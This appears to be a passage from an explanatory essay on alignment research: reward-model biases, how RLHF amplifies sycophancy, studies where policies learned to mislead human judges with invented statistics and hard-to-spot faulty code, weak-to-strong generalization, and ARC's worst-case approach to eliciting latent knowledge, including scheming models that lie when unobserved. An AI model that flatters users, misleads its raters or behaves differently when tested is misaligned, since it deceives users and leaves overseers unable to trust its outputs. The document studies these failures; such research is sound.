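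A reward model that fits its data perfectly can turn such a weak cue into a consistent preference. Suppose people choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The fitted score difference is only 0.18, but the model scores the jargon answer higher in every such pair. If three people judge each pair independently with the same 54.4% probability, their majority favours jargon in about 57% of pairs, so the model disagrees with the majority in the other 43%. A disagreement rate of about 40% therefore doesn't prove that a reward model fits its data poorly. The opposite signs of the two correlations are better evidence of a poor fit, although different people judged the test pairs and the training data.

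A reward model may not predict raters' judgments well, even though it is trained to do so. It can give too much weight to a cue that raters cared about only a little, and then its scores track neither the quality of the answers nor the raters' opinion of them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the models. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer people had rejected, and finetuned the reward models on the new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it fell most on vagueness, by 22.8 points. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure. The models hadn't overvalued those two features, so finetuning on the new pairs overcorrected the models. Developers need to know which features a reward model overvalues before they can fix it with this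 method.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy matters here because a sycophantic answer repeats a particular person's mistake. Researchers set the reward for false agreement in the experiment with suggestible evaluators, but with real comparisons they have to measure whether people reward it at all.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its assistants more helpful. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic they were. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

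Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. But the effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgements. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may reflect the effort put into each reply more than its truth, because the sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the user's mistake, it usually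 scored higher than the sycophantic reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 had rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up. They had no personal reason to want agreement, because they weren't the users who held the mistaken belief. More labels from the same kind of rater would therefore not fully correct the reward model.

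Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this added, the same reward model selected more truthful replies. It had evidently learned something about which replies were true, and part of the problem was that it gave this too little weight by default.

These results count all agreement with a user's views, including agreement that is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) accounted for this by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. They then took the share of comparisons in which the winning reply agreed more than the losing one, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The table gives the difference in percentage points for three collections.

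| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people favoured agreement only slightly, and often where agreement was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own requests, so the voter is often the person who made the claim. These voters favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships more strongly than agreement with valid factual claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values, leaned slightly the other way. The datasets also differ in, for example, which models wrote the replies, so raters' personal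 stake in the claims may not explain the whole difference.

The large number of valid claims can itself cause a problem, because when a user is right, an answer that agrees is also correct, and the labels don't show whether people preferred it for agreeing or for being correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data could teach a reward model to value agreement in general, even though people had good reasons for rewarding it. Jayabahu's probe had the same problem with conversations in which the true bit and the prescribed answer always matched.

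Newer reward models don't seem to exaggerate this bias. The four in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did. But developers increasingly use general language models as judges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

### When the labels leave the choice open

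A reward model can learn the wrong rule even from good labels. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to pick which of two answers follows an instruction better, then tested them on a different kind of task. They built 69 combinations of training and test data. In most training examples, one answer was clearly good and the other clearly bad, so the experiment tested how the models generalize rather than whether they copy raters' mistakes.

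In the first tests, a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, trained only on programming requests, picked the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. These tests didn't separate following instructions from other qualities of a good answer, so Clymer and colleagues wrote further tests that did. In one test, the instruction forbids a certain kind of answer but mentions that the responder would receive $100 for giving it. The reward models often favoured the forbidden answer. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

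Clymer and colleagues looked for a simpler rule that would explain these choices. They compared the 30-billion-parameter reward model with a rule that always picks the answer that is more predictable under the original pretrained model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct answer on only 66%.

This is surprising because the part of a reward model that produces the score starts out random, so it doesn't initially favor predictable text. Reward models didn't follow the simple rule much more closely when it had worked better in training (a correlation of only 0.2), which counts against the explanation that they learned to use predictability as a cue because the predictable answer was usually right. Clymer and colleagues suggest, on evidence they consider weak, that features common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, are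 more salient to a pretrained model. If they are right, training favors the more salient rule when the labels fit more than one, as it seems to in the experiments without labels.

Larger models transferred better between ordinary tasks, but did no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the simple rule. The models compared had 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

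The team also tried replacing ordinary finetuning with methods that read the model's activations, on the 15 pairings they found most useful. They measured each method's improvement over the simple rule as a share of the accuracy the model could reach when trained on the test task itself. The best method used the difference between the average activations for good and bad answers. It gained 12%, while ordinary finetuning gained 4% and perfect generalization would have gained about 48%. On 6 of the 15 pairings, even the best method's accuracy was close to chance or worse.

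### Better labels instead of more

Newer reward models do much better on a related test. In the hard category of RM-Bench, the wrong answer has a more impressive style than the correct one. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the first Skywork series was right in 49.3% of these cases, about as often as guessing. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 42.1%, so it tended to favour the wrong answer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a successor to the 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the same Llama model, and it scored 86.5%.

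The main change was in the data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small set, and language models labelled similar comparisons using the checked ones as examples. The researchers then looked for comparisons like those their current reward model got wrong, had those labelled too, and repeated the process. Finally, they used automatic checks to select more comparisons from the rest of the collection.

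One experiment measured how much the quality of human checking matters. A reward model trained on the starting data averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. The table shows the gain when people checked additional comparisons in each of three ways.

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance on what to look for | 1.1 |
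| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure for checking facts and code | 3.2 |

The method in the first row resembles ordinary preference labelling, and it barely helped. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't help at all. Liu and colleagues raised their final model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6 by reversing the labels on some of the comparisons they had discarded, so many of the original labels were apparently wrong.

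These results suggest that developers can prevent a reward model from learning many errors if someone can find them. The annotators succeeded because they could check factual claims with a search engine and run the code. Where no such check exists, the same procedure would probably catch fewer errors.

A small set of trusted labels can also correct a much larger set of flawed ones. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with many comparisons labelled by a machine and a few labelled by people. At each step, it computes how the model would change if trained on the machine's labels and if trained on people's labels for the same examples. The difference between the two changes shows how the machine's labels mislead training.

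Applying the whole correction would remove this bias on average, but a correction based on few human labels is noisy. Frankel and colleagues therefore apply only part of it. When machine labels are plentiful, the best weight is approximately

a = B² ÷ (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias, n is the number of human labels in the batch, and S measures the noise in the human signal that the machine's labels can't account for. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best weight is 0.5 with 100 human labels and about 0.91 with 1,000. The method estimates these quantities as it trains. Frankel and colleagues report that it beat earlier ways of combining the two kinds of labels when human labels were scarce. However, the method treats people's labels as correct, so if people share a misconception that the machine lacks, the correction would move the model towards that misconception.

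### From the score to the policy

A small error in a reward model matters more once a policy trains on it. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, because otherwise the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well. If λ is the strength of this penalty, the ideal policy gives answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where π₀ is the original model. An answer whose score rises by 0.12 therefore becomes e^(0.12/λ) times as likely relative to the others. This factor is 1.13 when λ is 1, but 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

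Suppose the original model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every answer that agrees gets an extra 0.12 points while the answers are otherwise equally good. The trained policy would agree 33% of the time with λ at 1, and 59% with λ at 0.1. A bias that moved raters by only three percentage points could almost double the rate of false agreement.

In practice, answers that agree with the user also differ in other ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of change depends on an average. If q is the share of the original model's answers that agree with the user, then as training begins to move the policy away from the original model, the agreement rate changes in proportion to

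q(1 − q) × (average score of answers that agree − average score of the rest)

Agreement becomes more common if answers that agree score higher on average, and less common if they score lower. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, these score gaps were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration. They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement. To penalise only false agreement, developers would need to know when the user is wrong.

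The role of the average may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When they sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers were less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback depended more on whether the user liked a text. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

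The reward model did worst when the policy produced many persuasive falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. A judge that always preferred the truth would have chosen a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because sometimes none of the samples were truthful.

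Replacing the human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony, which they had picked as likely to make a judge favour agreement. After 1,000 steps, the models whose judges emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the others. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

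### Can a policy learn to mislead its raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both a policy's true accuracy and people's opinion of it. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a coding model of the same size wrote short programs.

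For the reading task, the team tried one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. A small trial had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five people with experience in reading tasks, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The judges assessed the models' outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF. In the table, false approvals are the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after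 RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' work after RLHF, although its accuracy barely changed. In the second row, their judgments became less accurate than guessing. They spent about as much time on each item as before and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people much less often.

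The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading task, a trained model might support a wrong answer with invented statistics or a subtly flawed argument. The original model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. Wrong programs became more tangled after training and often passed every test the students wrote. A probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately sabotaged code in another model did little better than guessing on these mistakes.

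However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems when they examined the code. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it couldn't check answers against it. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage during training, and according to GPT-4o, that part was too short to settle about 88% of the questions. When the policy can't work out the answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound convincing.

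Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original result, in which reward rose while true accuracy fell. They then switched to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, had it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Reward and accuracy then rose together, and accuracy passed 70%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model or its prompts.

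The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. But their paper presented the setup as standard RLHF and didn't mention these details. The criticism applies to only part of the study, because Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and didn't repeat the tests with people. The programming result may be more reliable, since the policy saw the full problem in roughly two-thirds of cases, but the reward in that task came from a fixed pair of tests rather than a model of human choices.

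For ELK, the more important flaw is that the reading policy usually couldn't have known the right answer, so it learned to argue well for a guess rather than to hide something it knew. Giving both models the passage also removes the problem ELK is about, because the reward model can then check the answer. Neither team trained a policy that had the whole passage against a reward model that didn't, which would show whether a policy reports what it knows to a judge that can't check.

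## Why good results today may not bear on the worst case

Suppose a team trained a policy that could read the whole passage against a judge that couldn't, and the policy still reported what it knew. This would be encouraging, but it wouldn't solve the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. They wanted a training strategy that makes a model report what it knows however training shapes its internal workings, and an experiment only shows what training did to a few models.

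### How ARC tests a strategy

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests strategies on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes how the model and the human labeller might each represent the world, then looks for a bad reporter that this training could produce instead of a direct translator. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that the training would still produce the direct translator. If neither argument works, the builder has to propose another way to train the reporter.

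The breaker's story must be plausible but need not be likely. In one round, the builder suggests that AI assistants teach people enough to label scenes they would otherwise misjudge. A reporter that imitates unaided people would then make mistakes in training, which should count against it. The breaker answers that the predictor learned about the world by gradient descent (the automatic adjustment of its weights), while people and their assistants learn by forming ideas and testing them. Gradient descent may need far less computation to reach some kinds of knowledge, so assistants that could catch up might need much more than the predictor did. ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, training could produce a reporter that imitates the best-informed people the assistants can create, and it would still miss any tampering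 those people can't understand.

The breaker wins only if the model gives a clearly false answer to a concrete question, such as whether a diamond is in a room, when it knows the right answer. A wrong answer doesn't count if the trick also fools the model.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano shows how broadly he uses the word "plausible". In one of his stories, an AI system predicts everything by simulating atoms. He realised that this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. But the difficulty remained when he changed the story so that the system used some higher-level concepts unfamiliar to people, so he went back to improving the algorithm.

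### What a good experiment can change

No experiment can show that a strategy meets this standard, because the standard covers every plausible way that training could go. An experiment can show that a strategy falls short, since a failure that has happened is plausible, but a good result can only make failure less likely. How much less likely depends on which other hypotheses would have predicted the same result.

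Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has three hypotheses about a training method and then sees it do well in an experiment.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a good result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works for models of any ability | 30% | 90% | 39% |
| It works until models can simulate their labellers well | 40% | 90% | 52% |
| It already fails today | 30% | 20% | 9% |

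The developer can now mostly rule out that the method already fails. But the experiment hasn't changed the odds that a method which works today will break later. They are still four to three, and repeating the experiment a hundred times wouldn't change them.

Repeating the experiment is also a slow way to rule out rare failures, even in models just like those tested. If 300 independent training runs produce no human simulator, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs.

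Experiments would be more informative if the hypotheses predicted different results. To design such experiments, researchers need to know what might make success easier today than with a system that knows more than its overseers.

### Students that can predict their supervisors

Burns and colleagues call one such difference imitation saliency, meaning how easily a student can imitate its supervisor's errors. Their students were unlikely to learn the mistakes of a much smaller model. When the prompt stated the supervisor's answer, almost all of the students' improvement over the supervisor disappeared.

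A model that is good at predicting people would begin finetuning with much of a human simulator already in place. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, if 5% of the labels were wrong, a rule for the labeller's errors that took 1,000 nats to specify needed about 5,000 examples before its better fit to the labels outweighed its added complexity. If pretraining has already taught the model most of that rule, so that picking it out takes only 100 nats, about 500 examples are enough.

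Still, a model that can predict people's mistakes won't necessarily repeat them. The same pretraining probably gives a more capable model a better grasp of the truth, and finetuning might bring out either the mistakes or the truth. Researchers could test this by pretraining a strong student on a large amount of the weak supervisor's writing, then finetuning it on the supervisor's labels. If the student still corrected the supervisor's mistakes, there would be less reason to worry about imitation saliency. Newer models may already have had some of this pretraining, since the web now contains a lot of text by earlier language models.

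### Knowledge that people had already written down

Another difference is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training data very probably included simple science questions like the ones in their tests, with people's answers. It also included chess games, all by players rated at least 1800, who are much better than beginners. Finetuning may therefore have only had to bring out behaviour that people had already demonstrated in the training data. If a system worked out something unknown to people, its training data would contain no such demonstrations.

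Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment with images to see whether students can beat their supervisors without this help. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which learn from images without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures sorted into categories. The researchers used those labels to fit a linear classifier to each student's activations, then tested it on another 10,000 photos.

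| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students did better than AlexNet, so a student can improve on its supervisor using knowledge it didn't get from human labels. The ViT gained more accuracy than the ResNet (7.6 points against 4.1) but also fell further short of the accuracy it could reach with correct labels (10.7 points against 3.0).

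This only partly answers the worry about leakage. ImageNet's categories are things people can see and name, and a person could correct many of AlexNet's mistakes at a glance. The DINO models had also never learned to predict AlexNet's mistakes, so this experiment, like the others, is weak evidence about whether students imitate their supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting may work especially well on tasks that resemble text the model has seen. If so, some of the success of methods that use prompts to label data may not carry over to more capable systems. Wen and colleagues, who use such a method, couldn't check whether Llama had seen their test questions in pretraining. They point out that Claude's pretraining certainly didn't include the data for their Claude assistant. That rules out memorised examples, but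 Claude had still read a great deal of human writing about what makes an answer helpful or honest.

### Errors that people share

Small models and people may also get different things wrong. A small model often errs because it lacks knowledge or can't follow a complicated argument. People err for these reasons too, but also because they share misconceptions, get tired and want certain things to be true.

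Several later studies kept small models in the supervisor's role. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), several weak models label the data, and the student learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gives the most weight to the most accurate model, even though that model isn't identified in advance. This might work less well with human supervisors, because if most of them shared a wrong belief, the one who was right would look unreliable.

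*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) estimates how far to trust each label by asking the weak supervisor several times. A model that is guessing will tend to change its answer, but a person with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time. The paper lists as a limitation that its methods may not fully handle the subjectivity and variability of human labels.

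People might also make better supervisors than small models do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, students gained more from supervisors that were less like them, and people are presumably less like a large language model than small models are. But none of those students learned to predict its supervisor during pretraining, as every large language model learns to predict people.

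### Putting people in the supervisor's place

In 2023, Burns and colleagues suggested a direct check in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest models. The children would make human mistakes, and the researchers would know the right answers.

Wen and colleagues came close to this with their blog-post task, but they used people's labels only in prompts, and those labels were barely more accurate than chance. A more informative test needs people who are right often enough to teach the task and who make mistakes that the model could predict. Ye and colleagues finetuned students on people's answers, but those people were short of time, and they probably made different mistakes from people who don't understand the subject.

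*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses a related problem, that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder. It proposes using these specialists' weak signals to evaluate AI systems and design better ones without access to correct answers. This could make human supervision more useful, but whether a student copies its supervisors' mistakes is a separate question.

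Mathematics is now a good setting for the full test. AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm such a result even if nobody understands the proof.

Researchers could collect mathematical statements that have a machine-checked proof or disproof, show people the statements without the proofs, and use their judgements of which are true as training labels. The most useful test cases would be false statements that most mathematicians find believable, because a direct translator and a human simulator would give opposite answers on them.

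The researchers would also need a strong ceiling, trained on the verified answers. The results would have to be newer than the model's training data. Someone would have to check that each formal statement means the same as the version people saw, because a proof checker can't do that.

A good result would be strong evidence that students don't fall back on imitation once their supervisors are human. But the model might still work out each answer when asked, instead of reporting something it already represented. Truth in mathematics is also unusually well defined, so the test would be less informative about questions that involve vaguer concepts.

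### Good averages and bad cases

ELK is about the cases people get wrong, which may be a tiny part of a test. If people misjudge 10 scenes out of 1,000, a perfect human simulator scores 99% and a perfect direct translator scores 100%, even if those 10 scenes include every successful theft.

Burns and colleagues found that an average can hide failure on hard cases even when all the labels are correct. They finetuned models on easy chess puzzles, trying several maximum difficulty ratings from 800 to 1300, and then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. Even the models trained on only the easiest puzzles did well overall, and better than before finetuning. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

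Rare cases cause similar trouble. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for getting Llama models to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, when all or almost all of the unlabelled examples given to the methods were safe. The only method to score above 0.75 AUROC in these conditions was the probe fitted to labelled comparisons of numbers, which didn't use the unlabelled examples. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one.

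Researchers can deal with this by reporting results separately for the questions their supervisors get wrong, and by including many such questions in their tests. Developers who later rely on the method can't do the same with their own data, because they don't know which cases they have misjudged, so they may not notice a failure.

### Concepts with no human counterpart

A direct translator has to connect the model's concepts to human ones. This is easy if the model has something like the concept of a diamond. It is harder if the model represents only atoms, or if it uses principles that don't involve individual people to predict how societies will change. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts used to describe the world. They use these examples for simplicity, but they worry more about computations so messy that people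 wouldn't recognise any concepts in them. They note that much of what happens inside large language models already looks unfamiliar.

This kind of mismatch could change which reporter training produces. Suppose training produces whichever reporter takes less information to specify. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which might take 10 million bits however large the predictor is. A direct translator needs only the links between the predictor's concepts and human ones. For a small predictor, those links might take 1 million bits, so training would produce the direct translator and experiments would look perfect. For a much larger predictor with stranger concepts, the links might take 100 million bits, and training would produce the human simulator instead.

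The numbers are invented, but ARC's breaker uses this argument against any complexity penalty. A penalty on computation time does somewhat better, because a direct translator can reuse computation the predictor has already done, while a human simulator has to reason from the video. The breaker replies that human reasoning about the training scenes may take little computation, so for a big enough predictor it could still take less than translation. Christiano and colleagues find this reply less convincing than the earlier ones, because they think a clever choice of hard training questions might preserve the direct translator's advantage.

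The experiments described so far can't do much to settle this, because nearly all of them use concepts that people already have and that appear in the human text the models learned from. Burns and colleagues mention a more hopeful hypothesis, by the researcher John Wentworth, that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit. If that is right, translation might stay simple as models grow. Bao and colleagues found that more capable models represent a claim and its negation more consistently. This fits the hypothesis, but those models had also learned from human text.

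### Answers under pressure

In most of these experiments, the questions don't depend on the student's answers. They would in the SmartVault, because the system searches for plans that people approve of, and people would rely on the reporter when deciding. The search can therefore find plans that people approve because the reporter's answers about them are wrong.

Suppose a reporter wrongly calls a tampered scene safe only once in 10,000 times. On an ordinary test this would be an excellent result. But if the system considers 100,000 independent ways to tamper with the vault, the reporter will call about ten of them safe, and the chance that it calls none of them safe is e⁻¹⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000.

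Burns and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether a reward model that learns well from weak labels holds up when a policy trains against it. The sycophantic replies that Claude 2's reward model picked from thousands of candidates are a reason for doubt, although that reward model had learned from ordinary labels rather than weak ones.

Developers could limit how hard a system searches, and they can already test reporters against searches. A true direct translator should also be fairly hard to exploit, since a plan would have to fool the predictor as well as the people watching. But a stronger search might find mistakes in a reporter that a weaker one missed.

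### Students with aims of their own

These experiments also assume that the student isn't acting strategically. Canavan and colleagues say their work doesn't deal with scheming models, which might deliberately interfere with elicitation. Such a model could tell the truth whenever it expected someone to check and lie the rest of the time. If it recognised an experiment as a test, it would get the same PGR and error agreement as an honest model.

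Christiano and colleagues hope that a solution to ELK would help with this too. Both problems require a training method that favours an honest model over another model with the same loss. Probes may also help, because they don't depend on the model's cooperation. They recovered the truth from quirky models that gave false answers, but those models had no incentive to hide their knowledge.

### The case for relying on experiments

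The good results are still informative, since training real models is the most direct way to learn which reporter real training favours. The results could have been much worse: students could have copied nearly all of their supervisors' errors, but they corrected many of them. Even Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training on questions people can answer would produce an honest reporter. The model already has to understand the situation, so its most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

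ARC's game still rejects that strategy, because it treats a method that fails in one plausible case out of a thousand the same as a method that always fails. The difference matters a great deal to a developer who has to choose between them. If companies will build very capable systems whether or not anyone finds a guarantee, it makes sense to prefer the method that probably works.

A guarantee for arbitrarily capable systems may also be unnecessary. Some people hope that developers can get by with weaker systems, trained on tasks that break down into parts people can check. Those systems could then help solve the problem for stronger ones.

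Developers could also stop collecting labels on questions that people can't judge. Instead, they could train a model to follow instructions on tasks that people understand, then instruct it to report what it knows. This depends on easy-to-hard generalization, which has had mixed results. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models trained on ordinary instructions often learned something other than following them.

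Finally, researchers can work on the gaps one at a time. Burns and colleagues recommend listing the assumptions behind each result, checking whether the result survives when they change, and making each new experiment more like the real problem. Their image experiment did this for leakage, and the mathematics test would do it for human error. They also think good methods should be useful early on, for example by letting a model at the level of GPT-3 supervise GPT-4, and that it would be a bad sign if this never happened.

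This argument is strong as long as researchers can run the next experiment. But they can't run one on a system more capable than any that exists, and ARC worries that a method might stop working on just such a system. Burns and colleagues don't claim that high benchmark scores would be enough either. For high-stakes uses, they want to understand when and why a method works.

### Why ARC works on the worst case anyway

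Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on AI systems at about human level could fail soon after systems pass that level. Methods that rely on the system being unable to outsmart people are the most likely to fail this way. Researchers might get no clear warning until the danger was close, and if progress were fast, they might not have time to develop a replacement.

They also argue that the stricter goal could be easier to pursue. In *My research methodology*, Christiano points out that thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also consider very simple cases, since a method meant to work in every case should work in those too.

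Critics reply that the simple cases are unrealistic, because real networks don't work by simulating atoms or reasoning from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees that they don't, but he expects powerful models to do some things like this among many others. He has not seen a proposal that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple models would succeed on messy ones.

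He wanted theoretical and empirical work to go on at the same time. He saw a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible way to fail, and about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters. If theorists did find a good algorithm, he expected the practical work on it to be far larger than the theory.

In the ELK report, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Friedl and colleagues published theorems in 2026 that count against methods that depend only on a model's behaviour. ARC had already concluded that behaviour alone was probably not enough, so many of its proposals penalise a reporter for how it computes its answers.

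The argument about complexity implies that a reporter could switch from translating to simulating as the predictor grows and its concepts move away from human ones. Researchers could look for this switch by training reporters for increasingly large predictors on the same labels, then scoring them only on scenes that fool people. The GPT-4 experiments made a similar comparison between students of different sizes, and the larger ones copied fewer errors. But those errors came from small models, and the students already had human concepts for the answers. If the trend held with human labellers and less familiar concepts, it would be much better evidence than another high average at a single size.
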